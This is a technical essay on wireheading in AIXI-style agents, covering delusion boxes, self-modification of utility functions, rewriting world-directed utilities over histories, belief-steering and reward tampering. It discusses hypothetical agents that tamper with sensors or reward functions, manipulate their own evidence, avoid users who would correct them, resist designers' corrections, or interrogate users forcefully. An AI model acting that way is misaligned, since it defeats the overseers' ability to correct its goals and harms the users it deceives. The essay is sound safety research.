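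### A variable the agent observes but has to predict

In Hibbard's second example, the agent perceives the variable s, on which its utility depends. s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. Two hidden variables act as a clock that determines when this happens. At each step, the agent guesses what s will be at the next step, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right.

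If the box is off, the agent can predict s with certainty at three steps out of four. At the fourth step, it has a 0.5 probability of being right. Its expected utility per step is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it never learns s, so its expected utility per step is 0.5.

Suppose the designer had instead defined the utility by comparing the guess with the reading. The agent could then have the box output whatever it had guessed, and it would be right every time:

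| | Utility compares the guess with s | Utility compares the guess with the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Box off | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Box always on | 0.5 | 1 |

The function that compares the guess with the reading is history-based, because it takes both an action and a percept as inputs. Including actions is therefore necessary for Hibbard's method but not enough to keep the agent from using the box. The utility also has to depend on s itself, with the reading used only as evidence about s.

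Hibbard compares an agent that never uses the box with one that always does, but an agent could also use it some of the time. The agent needs only one accurate observation of s in every four steps. If it observes s right after the random change, it knows the next three values in advance, so it can turn the box on during those three steps and still have an expected utility of 0.875. The example therefore shows that the agent will not use the box all the time, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid the box when it already knows s.

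### Not wanting false percepts and wanting true ones

A world-directed agent gains nothing from false percepts as such, but it has a positive reason to avoid them only while it needs the information that accurate percepts would provide.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has only examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. For the claim that false percepts bring no gain, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* supplies a short general proof. It divides the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors. Suppose the utility function depends only on the inner state x. The expected utility of an action a is then

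Σ P(x | a) · u(x).

The delusion does not appear in this formula. If two actions lead to each inner state with the same probability, they have the same expected utility, whatever they do to the agent's percepts. With these probabilities fixed, a delusion that can change the utility of a state by at most ε can change an action's expected utility by at most ε.

This theorem covers an agent that acts only once, so it has no later decisions that better information could improve. The theorem shows that the agent is indifferent to false percepts, not that it avoids them. It also assumes that utility ignores the delusion, which rules out functions like the earlier one that ranks deluded states highest. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* adds that Hibbard considers his functions different in spirit from those in the theorem, although a similar argument seems to apply to both.

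Hibbard offers a general explanation for the claim that the agent has a positive reason to avoid false percepts. He argues that the agent needs to "sharpen the probabilities" of the hidden states to maximize its utility, so it has to keep observing. This is too strong, because better knowledge doesn't raise expected utility by itself. Suppose Hibbard believes with probability 0.8 that his dogs are happy, and his utility is 1 if they are happy and 0 if they are not. If he goes to look, he has a 0.8 chance of finding them happy and a 0.2 chance of finding them unhappy, so his expected utility is still 0.8 unless what he finds could change what he does next.

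Both of Hibbard's examples meet this condition by design, since the agent's utility depends on making correct guesses. The greenhouse agent also meets it because it has a backup stove. If it had no stove and could take no other action, an accurate reading would be useless to it.

Hibbard grants that an agent can lose its reason to observe in a deterministic environment, because once it has learned an accurate model, it can predict every state without looking. If there were no flips in his first example, an agent that knew its place in the cycle could leave the box on forever and still guess r correctly, so it would have no reason to turn the box on or off. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* responds that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so an agent can never learn to predict it perfectly.

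This reply is reasonable for most real tasks, but randomness alone doesn't make percepts useful. The world in the second example is random, yet three out of four readings are useless to the agent. The next percept matters only if it could improve a later decision. If it couldn't, the agent would cut itself off from the world for even a small benefit. For example, it might turn off the greenhouse camera to save electricity, which does the plants no harm if the agent's model is accurate.

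The agent may be wrong about whether it still needs to observe. Suppose the training period in the first example lasts only 50 steps. The probability that no flip occurs in that time is 0.61. The agent would then adopt a model without flips, because that model is shorter and fits the history perfectly. It would calculate that it could turn on the box without any loss, but its guesses would actually become no better than chance. If it left the box off, it would eventually see a flip and correct its model, but it would have no reason to prefer leaving the box off. A training period of 500 steps would reduce the probability of seeing no flips to less than 1 percent. Hibbard's requirement that the agent have an accurate model therefore matters both for getting the utility right and for deciding whether to keep checking the model.

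### Would the agent rewrite its utility function?

An agent that leaves its percepts alone but can modify its own program might still take a shortcut by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Hibbard compares this to becoming addicted to methamphetamine, which he would not do. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and the people close to him. He cares about them now, so he judges that future to be bad.

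His 2012 paper turns this into a proof. After each history, a policy now returns both an action and the policy that will choose the next action. The value of a policy is the utility at the current step plus γ times the value of what follows, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that discounts later utility. Let π\* be the policy that always picks the highest-value pair of action and next policy. It keeps itself whenever that is among the best options.

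π\* keeps itself because handing control to a different policy, π′, is never strictly better. Suppose it were strictly better after some history. The value of handing over is an average over the possible next percepts, so π′ would have to be worth more than π\* after at least one of them. Both policies get the same utility at that moment, so π′ would have to choose a better combination of action and next policy than π\* does. This is impossible because π\*, by definition, always chooses the best combination.

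Hibbard makes three assumptions. The first is that the discount γ is constant, so that the agent makes the same trade-offs later as it would make now. Suppose instead that an agent counts only its utility at the current step and the next one, and that at step 2 it must choose between a utility of 1 immediately and a utility of 2 at step 3. It will then prefer to wait for the 2. But at step 1 it does not count step 3, so it would gain by rewriting itself to take the 1.

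Hibbard also assumes that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program. This assumption excludes the mortal agents in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, whose code the environment can overwrite.

The remaining assumption is that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that with this assumption, Hibbard proves only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, and other optimal policies might. They show that his statement holds even for an agent that ignores how a rewrite would affect its later actions. Such an agent assigns the same value to keeping its program and ruining it, so it could damage itself and still count as optimal by its own calculation.

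Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that predict how their rewritten selves would act and judge the results by their current utility function. Every optimal policy for such an agent makes only harmless changes. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1 permanently. An agent that judges each future step by the utility function it will have then makes the change. An agent that judges the future by its current function doesn't, because it predicts that it would win fewer games afterward. They also note that this second kind of agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function.

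As Hibbard remarks, his proof works for any utility function, not just model-based ones. A reward-maximizing agent, whose utility function simply returns the latest reward, would therefore also keep its utility function and go on using the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about their chess player, which might keep its utility function but alter the chess program to give a high reward without a win. Hibbard's proof shows that, under its assumptions, an agent will keep whichever kind of utility function it starts with. It gives no reason to choose a utility function over the world rather than one over percepts.

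The proof also treats changing the utility function as an action that the agent evaluates by its current function. Hibbard later observed that this leaves out agents designed to redefine their utility function at regular intervals. A model-based utility function needs such updates as the agent's model improves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warns that the updates can conflict with the utility function they are supposed to improve. The agent might calculate that removing the updates from its program would yield more utility by its current, approximate function.

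## Can every world-directed utility be rewritten as a function of the agent's history?

Hibbard's agent averages its utility over the hidden states of a single model, so the result depends only on the history, even if the designer wrote a function about plants or dogs. The same averaging works across all the programs AIXI keeps. Under fairly mild conditions, any world-directed utility has a history-based counterpart that leads to the same choices.

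### Moving the utility inside the sum

In a 2012 post on LessWrong, Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts. Heinisch conceded that this makes the designer's job strictly harder, because the designer has to know the utility function in advance. A commenter doubted that the change would let a machine with only sensory data tell real utility from apparent utility.

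Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see. It can penalize actions that look like tampering, but the agent will exploit any gap in the description of those actions, so the penalty has to be perfect. Mennen instead proposed a utility function that takes an environment program and the agent's actions as input. A deterministic program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in the environment, including the percepts and internal states, so the function needs no other input.

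AIXI's usual formula has no obvious place for such a function. The agent considers each sequence of percepts it might receive and multiplies the total reward in the sequence by the sequence's probability. To get that probability, it adds up the weights of all the programs that return the sequence. Leaving out a constant, one sequence of m steps contributes

(r₁ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over the programs q that return these percepts in response to these actions. The rewards multiply the finished sum, in which the separate programs no longer appear. But the rewards are part of the percepts, so they are the same for every program in the sum, and Mennen could move them inside it without changing the result:

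Σ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Inside the sum, each term belongs to one program. Mennen then replaced the rewards with a function of that program and the actions:

Σ U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Two programs that return the same percepts can now have different utilities.

The greenhouse example needs a little more detail to fit this form, because its programs must now be deterministic. Suppose there are three programs, one for each kind of night. The agent can also wait, which means leaving the heat off and the thermometer uncovered.

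| Program | Weight | Heat | Wait | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild night | 0.2 | Plants warm, reads "warm" | Plants warm, reads "warm" | Plants warm, reads "warm" |
| Cold night | 0.6 | Plants warm, reads "warm" | Plants cold, reads "cold" | Plants cold, reads "warm" |
| Freezing night | 0.2 | Plants cold, reads "cold" | Plants cold, reads "cold" | Plants cold, reads "warm" |

Let U be 1 if the plants are warm and 0 if they are cold. Heating has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, as before. Waiting and covering each have an expected utility of 0.2, because either way the plants are warm only on mild nights.

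### Averaging over the programs

In 2013 Heinisch replied with a lemma that utility functions that take a program and those that take only the history are equally expressive. One direction is trivial, because any history-based function can be treated as a program-specific one that assigns the same value whichever program is true.

For the other direction, let w(q) be the prior weight of program q, and let W(h) be the total weight of the programs that fit a complete history h, one that runs to the end of the agent's life. Define

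u(h) = Σ w(q) · U(q, a) / W(h),

where a is the sequence of actions in h and the sum runs over the programs that fit h. This is the average of the program-specific utilities, weighted by each program's probability given the history.

Now take any policy p. An agent that maximizes u assigns p the value Σ W(h) · u(h), summed over the histories that p could lead to. The W(h) in front cancels the W(h) in the denominator, which leaves

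Σₕ Σ w(q) · U(q, a),

with the inner sum running over the programs that fit h. Once the policy is fixed, each deterministic program leads to exactly one history, so each program appears in this double sum exactly once. The total is therefore the sum of w(q) · U(q, a) over all programs, which is the value that Mennen's agent assigns to p. The two agents agree on the value of every policy, so they make the same choices.

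In the greenhouse, the averages are as follows.

| History | Programs that fit | Rewritten utility |
|---|---|---|
| Heated, reads "warm" | Mild, cold | (0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 1 |
| Heated, reads "cold" | Freezing | 0 |
| Waited, reads "warm" | Mild | 1 |
| Waited, reads "cold" | Cold, freezing | 0 |
| Covered, reads "warm" | All | 0.2/1 = 0.2 |

Heating leads to a "warm" reading with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Covering always leads to a "warm" reading, so its expected utility is 0.2. The function doesn't refer to plants, but it ranks heating above covering, as a utility function over the plants would.

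A function of readings alone cannot give "warm" both 1 and 0.2. It could still produce the right choice if heating and covering were the only actions. Let "warm" be worth 0.2 and "cold" be worth 3.2. Heating then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.8 and covering has 0.2, which are the correct values. This works only because the agent never gets a "cold" reading when it covers the thermometer. If the agent could also wait, waiting would have an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.6, and the agent would let the plants freeze.

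No other pair of utilities for the two readings does better. The probability of a "warm" reading is 0.2 after waiting, 0.8 after heating and 1 after covering, so the expected utility of heating always lies between the other two. An agent that prefers "warm" readings covers the thermometer, an agent that prefers "cold" readings waits, and no agent with a utility over readings strictly prefers to heat. The equivalence therefore does not extend to utilities over percepts alone, because the rewriting depends on the record of the agent's actions.

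The derivation also rearranges a sum over infinitely many programs, which is valid only if the sum converges, so Mennen assumes a bounded utility function. Suppose instead that U counts the warm plants. A program 40 bits longer than another has about a trillionth of its weight, but the extra bits may be enough to specify a greenhouse with 10¹⁰⁰ plants. The number of plants grows faster than the weights shrink, so the expected utility has no finite value.

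*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) proves that if an agent gives every computable environment some probability and has a computable, unbounded utility function over percepts, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. De Blanc was uneasy about the restriction to percepts, which he compared to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than their families. He pointed out that his theorem does not cover other utility functions. For those, convergence depends on the function. Heinisch noted that a history-based utility always has a finite expectation if the agent lives for finitely many steps and can receive finitely many percepts, because there are only finitely many histories. But the expectation of a world-based utility such as the plant count can diverge after a single step, because infinitely many programs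 fit every history.

### What the rewriting loses

The value of 0.2 for a covered thermometer depends on a belief about the weather. If an engineer moves the agent to a colder region and replaces its prior, the plant-directed utility stays the same, but the rewritten function is out of date.

Suppose the new prior gives mild nights no weight, cold nights 0.1 and freezing nights 0.9. Heating now has an expected utility over plants of 0.1, while waiting and covering have 0, so the plant-directed agent heats. An agent with the new prior and the old history-based function also values heating at 0.1, but it covers the thermometer because it still values a covered thermometer at 0.2. That value is an average under the old prior, which gave mild nights some weight. To correct this, the engineer has to recompute the average under the new prior, which gives a covered thermometer a utility of 0.

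Evidence does not cause the same problem. Suppose the agent sees a forecast before it acts, and the forecast reads "mild" before mild nights and "frost" before all others. Each history now includes the forecast, and the rewritten function assigns 1 to "forecast mild, covered, reads warm" and 0 to "forecast frost, covered, reads warm". The function contained both values before the forecast arrived, and the forecast only determines which one can apply. The agent can therefore keep revising its beliefs as it learns without anyone revising its utility function.

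This limits what an observer can infer from behavior. A designer who cares nothing for plants could happen to assign the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0.2 directly to the five histories in the table. With the original prior, that designer's agent would choose exactly as the plant-directed agent does and have the same reasons to gather information. If both agents had a backup stove, they would give up the same amount to keep the picture off the thermometer, since they agree on the value of every policy. An observer who sees only their choices under one prior cannot tell which agent values plants and which values entries in its own record. The observer would have to replace the prior, as the engineer did, or read the agents' programs.

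An observer who doesn't know the prior can infer less about the agent's utility function from its choices, because a program's weight and utility appear in Mennen's formula only as a product. A second agent might give mild nights a weight of 0.4, cold nights 0.4 and freezing nights 0.2, and value warm plants at 0.5 on a mild night and 1.5 on a cold one. It considers mild nights twice as likely as the original agent does and values warm plants on them half as much. The products for mild and cold nights are still 0.2 and 0.6, so both agents make the same choices.

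The distinction still matters to a designer. "The plants are warm" is a short description if the programs have a state for the plants, whereas the history-based function needs a value for every history. With three actions and two readings, there are about 60 million histories of ten steps, too many to assign values to by hand. The practical way to compute the history-based function is to average the world-directed one.

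The hypotheses also have to be programs or other objects with internal states. A probability distribution over percepts specifies how likely each reading is after each action, but it doesn't represent the plants. If the agent's hypotheses were only such distributions, a utility function could depend on which distribution is true, but not on the unseen parts of the greenhouse.

The rewritten function may also be harder to compute. Suppose that a program can approximate each U(q, a) from below, with estimates that rise toward the true value and never exceed it. If the utilities are not negative, the program can approximate the sum of w(q) · U(q, a) in the same way. But the rewritten function divides this sum by W(h), which the program can also only approximate from below. If the current estimates are 0.3 for the sum and 0.4 for W(h), the quotient is 0.75. If the estimate of W(h) then rises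 to 0.6, the quotient falls to 0.5. The quotients still approach the true value, but none of them is guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Leike and Hutter (2017) found the same pattern in the universal prior. A program can approximate the prior probability of a sequence from below, but in general it can't approximate conditional probabilities, which require a division, from either below or above. Heinisch tentatively preferred program-specific utilities on these grounds. But the difficulty affects the function more than the agent's choices, because W(h) cancels when the agent compares policies, so an agent that uses Mennen's formula never has to divide.

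### Does the form of the function prevent tampering?

Defining a utility function over programs and actions doesn't by itself keep an agent from tampering, although Mennen claimed that with such a function there is "no danger of the agent wireheading". One such function is the total reward that the program returns for those actions. An agent with that function is AIXI, which uses the delusion box if it is confident enough that it has one.

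The equivalence also means that whatever protection a program-specific function provides, some history-based function provides too. Mennen had complained that a history-based penalty for tampering would have to be perfect. The rewritten greenhouse function contains such a penalty, since it values "covered, reads warm" at 0.2 and "heated, reads warm" at 1. The designer did not have to list forbidden actions to get it, because it follows from the utility over plants and the agent's beliefs about what a covered thermometer shows. It would also cover methods of tampering the designer had never thought of, provided the agent understood what they did. Writing the function over programs therefore makes the penalty easier to specify, but does not add expressive power.

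It also depends on the programs containing plants. Mennen wrote that the utility function only has to compute everything that happens and decide how desirable it is. But Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI with Hutter, points out in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that a program can predict AIXI's percepts very well without computing things while AIXI is not perceiving them.

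Heinisch offered a further lemma, that a "well-specified" utility function is enough to keep an agent of this kind from building a delusion box. For the proof, Heinisch assumes that a single action, available only at the last step, builds the box according to some programs but does something else according to others. Heinisch also assumes that the designers could identify all the programs in which the action builds a box, and assigned a utility of 0 to taking the action in any of them. Those programs then add nothing to the action's expected utility, so the agent takes the action only if its value in the remaining programs, where it does something useful, exceeds the total value of every alternative.

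The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a greenhouse has an unmarked switch. Pressing it has a 0.3 chance of building a box, which has a utility of 0, and a 0.7 chance of turning on a better heater, which has a utility of 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the best alternative is worth 0.6, the agent presses the switch and has a 0.3 chance of building a box. The proof shows that the agent won't press the switch for the sake of the box, not that it will never build one. The proof also assumes that 0 is the lowest utility. If every alternative were worth −1, an agent that was certain the switch would build a box would still press it.

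The bigger problem is that the proof assumes the designers have already recognized every program in which some action amounts to tampering and penalized each one. This is the perfect penalty that Mennen thought nobody could write. No algorithm could identify these programs in general either, because questions about what an arbitrary program will do are often undecidable. Giving box-building a value of 0 in every case also attaches value to a procedure, as the earlier function that rewarded only heating did. If the agent covers the thermometer on a mild night, the plants are still warm, so the utility over plants is 1, but the rule in the proof gives 0.

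Heinisch's diagnosis of Ring and Orseau's agents is more persuasive than the lemma. On this view, the utility functions of the reward, goal and prediction agents are easy to get wrong, because designers assign a value to each history while imagining one way it could come about, and the agent finds a more likely way. In Heinisch's example, designers reward the steps that lead to rescuing a damsel in distress and get an agent that rescues a princess in a Super Mario game. The greenhouse camera example involves the same mistake, since the designer was picturing warm plants when giving a reading of "warm" a utility of 1.

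### AIXI with any continuous utility

The formulas so far assume that the agent's life has a last step. Without one, there may be no best policy. Mennen gives an example with two actions, a and b. The utility is 0 if the agent never takes b, and 1 − 1/n if it first takes b at step n. Waiting one more step before taking b is always slightly better, so the agent takes a forever and ends up with 0, although it could have had 0.999 by taking b at step 1,000.

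Wyeth and Hutter use nearly the same example as Mennen in their December 2025 paper to motivate a continuity condition. A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among the histories that share its first n steps both approach its own utility as n grows. The utility function in Mennen's example is not continuous, because the history in which the agent never takes b has a utility of 0, but one that matches it for 999 steps can have a utility of 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists when the utility function is continuous and the agent has finitely many actions and percepts.

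A function that counts warm readings and halves the value of each successive night is continuous, because everything after night n adds at most 2^(−n). A function that returns 1 if every reading is "warm" and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a single cold reading, however late, changes the utility from 1 to 0. That function still has a best policy, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for one to exist. For functions with no best policy, Mennen suggests choosing a tiny number ε and permanently following any policy whose expected utility is within ε of the upper limit.

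Wyeth and Hutter list Mennen's functions, Hibbard's functions and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents as earlier suggestions, and write that their work "subsumes all of these examples." Their utility functions take only histories as input, so the claim covers Mennen's functions only if those are rewritten in a way like Heinisch's. The claim holds for an agent with a finite life, because a function of finitely many steps is always continuous. It needs a qualification for an infinite life, because Mennen requires continuity only in the actions, and for each program separately, which does not guarantee that the average over programs is continuous in the history.

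Suppose one program returns "warm" forever, and for each n another returns "warm" for n nights and "cold" after that, whatever the agent does. Let U be 0 for the first program and 1 for the others. U is constant for any given program, so it satisfies Mennen's condition. The rewritten function assigns 0 to an endless run of "warm" and 1 to any run that eventually switches to "cold", so it isn't continuous. The example is harmless because the agent's actions make no difference, but it shows that some of Mennen's functions don't meet Wyeth and Hutter's definition once rewritten.

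An infinite life also means accounting for programs that stop returning percepts. AIXI cannot exclude them from its prior, because no algorithm can determine which programs will stop. For example, after some history, the probability that the next percept is "warm" might be 0.6 and "cold" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 on programs that return no more percepts.

If the missing 0.1 is the probability of the agent's death, the designer has to assign a utility to a history that ends early. If it represents ignorance, any part of it could belong to either reading, so the probability of "warm" could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7. For the case of ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule called the Choquet integral, which evaluates each policy under the least favorable distribution in the range. With a utility of 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold", the rule gives 0.6.

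The agent's decision can depend on whether the end of its percepts is treated as death or as ignorance of what follows. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the reward at each step equals the number of the action, 1 or 2, and the reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). Each time the agent takes action 2, there is a probability of 1/2 that the percepts end before it receives the reward. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the percepts is death and gives no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so action 1 is better. Under the pessimistic rule, the agent assumes it will receive the lowest possible reward at every step after the percepts end. That reward is 1 in this environment, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and is better. The two calculations agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death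 does.

Wyeth argues in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that interpreting the end of percepts as the agent's death is somewhat forced. Percepts are most likely to end after histories with short descriptions, and many of those have nothing to do with the agent's destruction, which can happen only once. AIXI could also expect its hardware to fail without expecting its percepts to end. For example, it might predict an endless blank screen and actions that no longer have any effect.

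In general, a rewritten utility over plants still needs the death reading, because a program that has stopped returning percepts can go on computing, and its plants can stay warm. Averaging over the programs that stop at a given point may therefore give the broken-off history a high utility. The pessimistic rule instead gives it the value of its worst possible continuation, in which the plants might freeze. But the pessimistic rule has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, nonnegative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the pessimistic value of the best policy from below. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail when designers assign other utilities to broken-off histories.

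These results are provisional. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs. He also says he does not imagine it is easy to write down a utility function for AIXI that is both safe and useful.

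## Can an agent raise its utility by steering what it will believe?

An agent that values plants gains nothing from a false reading in itself, but it might gain from a false belief, because it computes its utility from a learned model and its actions affect what it learns next. Whether it does depends on which model it uses to score a possible future.

### Three ways to score a future

Suppose the greenhouse has a closed back room, and the agent's utility is the share of plants there that are alive. Two programs fit the agent's history. In program A, which has probability 0.6, a fifth of the plants are alive. In program B, which has probability 0.4, all of them are. The expected utility is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52.

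The agent can open the door and look. It can also check a lamp on the wall with an unreliable sensor. The lamp is always green if all the plants are alive (B), but it is also green two times in three if only a fifth are (A). The agent will see green with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. After a green lamp, A and B each have a probability of 0.5. After a red lamp, A is certain. Opening the door or checking the lamp doesn't affect the plants.

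A present-model agent scores every future with the program it considers most probable now. That program is A, so the agent's score is 0.2 whatever it looks at. The score is too low, but the agent can't raise it by choosing its evidence.

An averaging agent updates the probabilities of all its programs and averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities. Its score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 after a green lamp and 0.2 after a red one. Before it looks, it expects a score of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is also its score if it never looks.

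A later-model agent scores a future with the single program it will consider most probable by then. If ties go to B, a green lamp gives it a score of 1 and a red lamp gives it 0.2. Its expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

| | Present-model agent | Averaging agent | Later-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at nothing | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| Opens the door | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Checks the lamp | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

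The later-model agent prefers the bad test to the good one. Once it has seen a green lamp, its score is 1, and opening the door would lower its expected score to 0.6, so it keeps the door shut even if opening it carries no penalty. If switching on the lamp took power from the heater and lowered utility by 0.1 whichever program is true, the agent would still switch it on, for a score of 0.74. The agent manipulates its beliefs as it does with the delusion box, but through percepts that nobody has falsified.

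The example does not need a tie. If the lamp were green 65 percent of the time under A, a green lamp would make B slightly more probable than A, and the score would be about 0.83. However, B's probability after the test must average 0.4, its probability before the test, and B needs a probability of at least 0.5 to be the best program. So no test can make B the best program with a probability above 0.8 or give a score above 0.84.

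The averaging agent's immunity is a case of the law of total expectation. Let e be the percept that follows action a, and let U(q, a) be the utility of the action if program q is true. The score the agent expects to have after the percept is

Σₑ P(e | a) · Σ P(q | a, e) · U(q, a),

where the inner sum runs over the programs. P(e | a) · P(q | a, e) is the probability that q is true and e arrives. Adding this up over all percepts leaves the probability of q, so the whole expression equals

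Σ P(q) · U(q, a).

The percept no longer appears in the sum. The agent can still raise the sum by changing the plants, and a percept can be worth having if it improves a later decision, as the thermometer reading did for the agent with a stove. But the agent gains nothing just by moving its beliefs in a pleasant direction. The law does not limit the later-model agent because that agent treats a probability of 0.5 as if it were 1 instead of averaging.

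The derivation assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that its choice of action is not itself evidence about which program is true. If the agent could edit its learning rule so that it became certain of B whatever it saw, the probabilities in the formula would be wrong, and an agent that scored the future with them would expect a utility of 1. An averaging agent that can edit itself therefore has to score the edited future with its current learning rule.

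### Which model does Hibbard's agent use?

Hibbard's agent keeps a single program, so it is not an averaging agent, but it is not entirely clear from his 2012 paper which of the other two types it is. The agent's model is λ(h), the best program for the history h, and its utility function also takes a history h, which may be a future one. He argues that the utility is computable because the model is a computable function of h. Taken literally, this means the agent infers a new model for each future it imagines, which would make it a later-model agent. It would then favor the lamp, even though it predicts the lamp's color with A alone. It would expect green with probability 2/3, for an expected score of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.2, or about 0.73, instead of 0.2.

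The rest of the paper suggests the opposite. In both of his examples, the model stays the same after the training period. He also remarks that an agent cannot evaluate a better prediction model by looking ahead with its current one, and has to learn the better model from its history.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* resolves the question by giving the utility function two arguments, u(hₘ, h). The agent infers its model from hₘ, the history so far, and uses that model to score h, a longer history that might follow. At any given moment it scores every future with the same model, so it is a present-model agent. The model can still change over time, because the agent periodically replaces hₘ with its current history, perhaps at every step. The 2012 paper notes that the descriptions in the utility function may then refer to different parts of the model.

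In this clearer version, Hibbard's agent can't raise its present score just by steering its later beliefs, because the score doesn't depend on them. But those beliefs will guide its later actions. Suppose it can replant the back room, which gives a utility of 0.7 under either program. If it checks the lamp first and sees green, it will adopt B and leave the plants alone, which is worth only 0.2 according to A. If it foresaw this, it would value checking the lamp first at 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.7, or about 0.37, so it would avoid checking. It would reason the same way even if B were true, because all its forecasts come from A.

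This is a small instance of the conflict the book warns about, in which an agent has a reason to block updates to its own utility function. The conflict arises only for an agent that predicts those updates, and an agent that follows the book's planning formula does not. The formula uses the present utility function to choose the best action at every later step, so the agent plans as if it would never update. It would expect to replant no matter what the lamp showed, and would have no reason to avoid the lamp.

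### Tampering with the reward function

The same split appears in the 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna study these incentives with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's decisions, the quantities it maximizes and everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its utility.

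In the greenhouse, if the agent's utility depends on the thermometer's readings, covering the thermometer changes the reading, which directly changes utility. If its utility depends on the plants, the reading affects utility only through a later decision, such as whether to light the stove. A second rule covers this case. If every chain from a thing to the agent's utility passes through the agent's own later actions, its only reason to influence that thing is to make it more informative.

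A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it derives an agent's incentives from a given causal graph. If the graph omits a real arrow, the conclusion may be false. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists deception, manipulation, and reward tampering among the problems that researchers have modeled with this approach.

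Everitt and his coauthors distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into reward, from tampering with its inputs. In their example of the first kind, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

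One remedy is to score the whole future with the reward function in force now. If Θₜ is the reward function at step t, Sₜ the state and k the present step, the agent maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

This is the present-model agent's rule applied to the reward function. The same rule kept the chess program from exploiting its bug. But the later function will still determine the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function would determine all its actions has no reason to avoid the user or to use the tiles, so it collects diamonds. Hibbard's planning formula describes an agent of this second type. The drawback is that such an agent also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents.

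Another remedy is to have the agent treat the right reward function as a fact about the world that it must discover. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent could carry it out by updating its beliefs about the environment with Bayes' rule and then averaging over the reward functions that each environment implies. The averaging agent's derivation applies here too, with reward functions in place of utilities, so the reward function the agent expects to learn, on average, is the same whatever it does. A process with this weaker property is called "unriggable".

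Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the parents always agree, their answer reveals a fact that the child cannot change. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask, and so asks the mother. The later-model agent did something similar with the lamp. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that an agent with a riggable process may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering, as the later-model agent did when it gave up 0.1 for the lamp.

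An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black in a chess game, and it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process prevents this because the environment alone determines the reward function.

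*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. The agent can infer the intended reward function from what the user says and does, or it can predict which reward function the user would have settled on if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Either way, the agent may still want more information and might interrogate the user forcefully to get it. The inference also relies on an assumption about how the user's behavior relates to the user's wishes, which the agent can't test because it never observes the intended reward. An agent that uses the second method may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the hypothetical policy.

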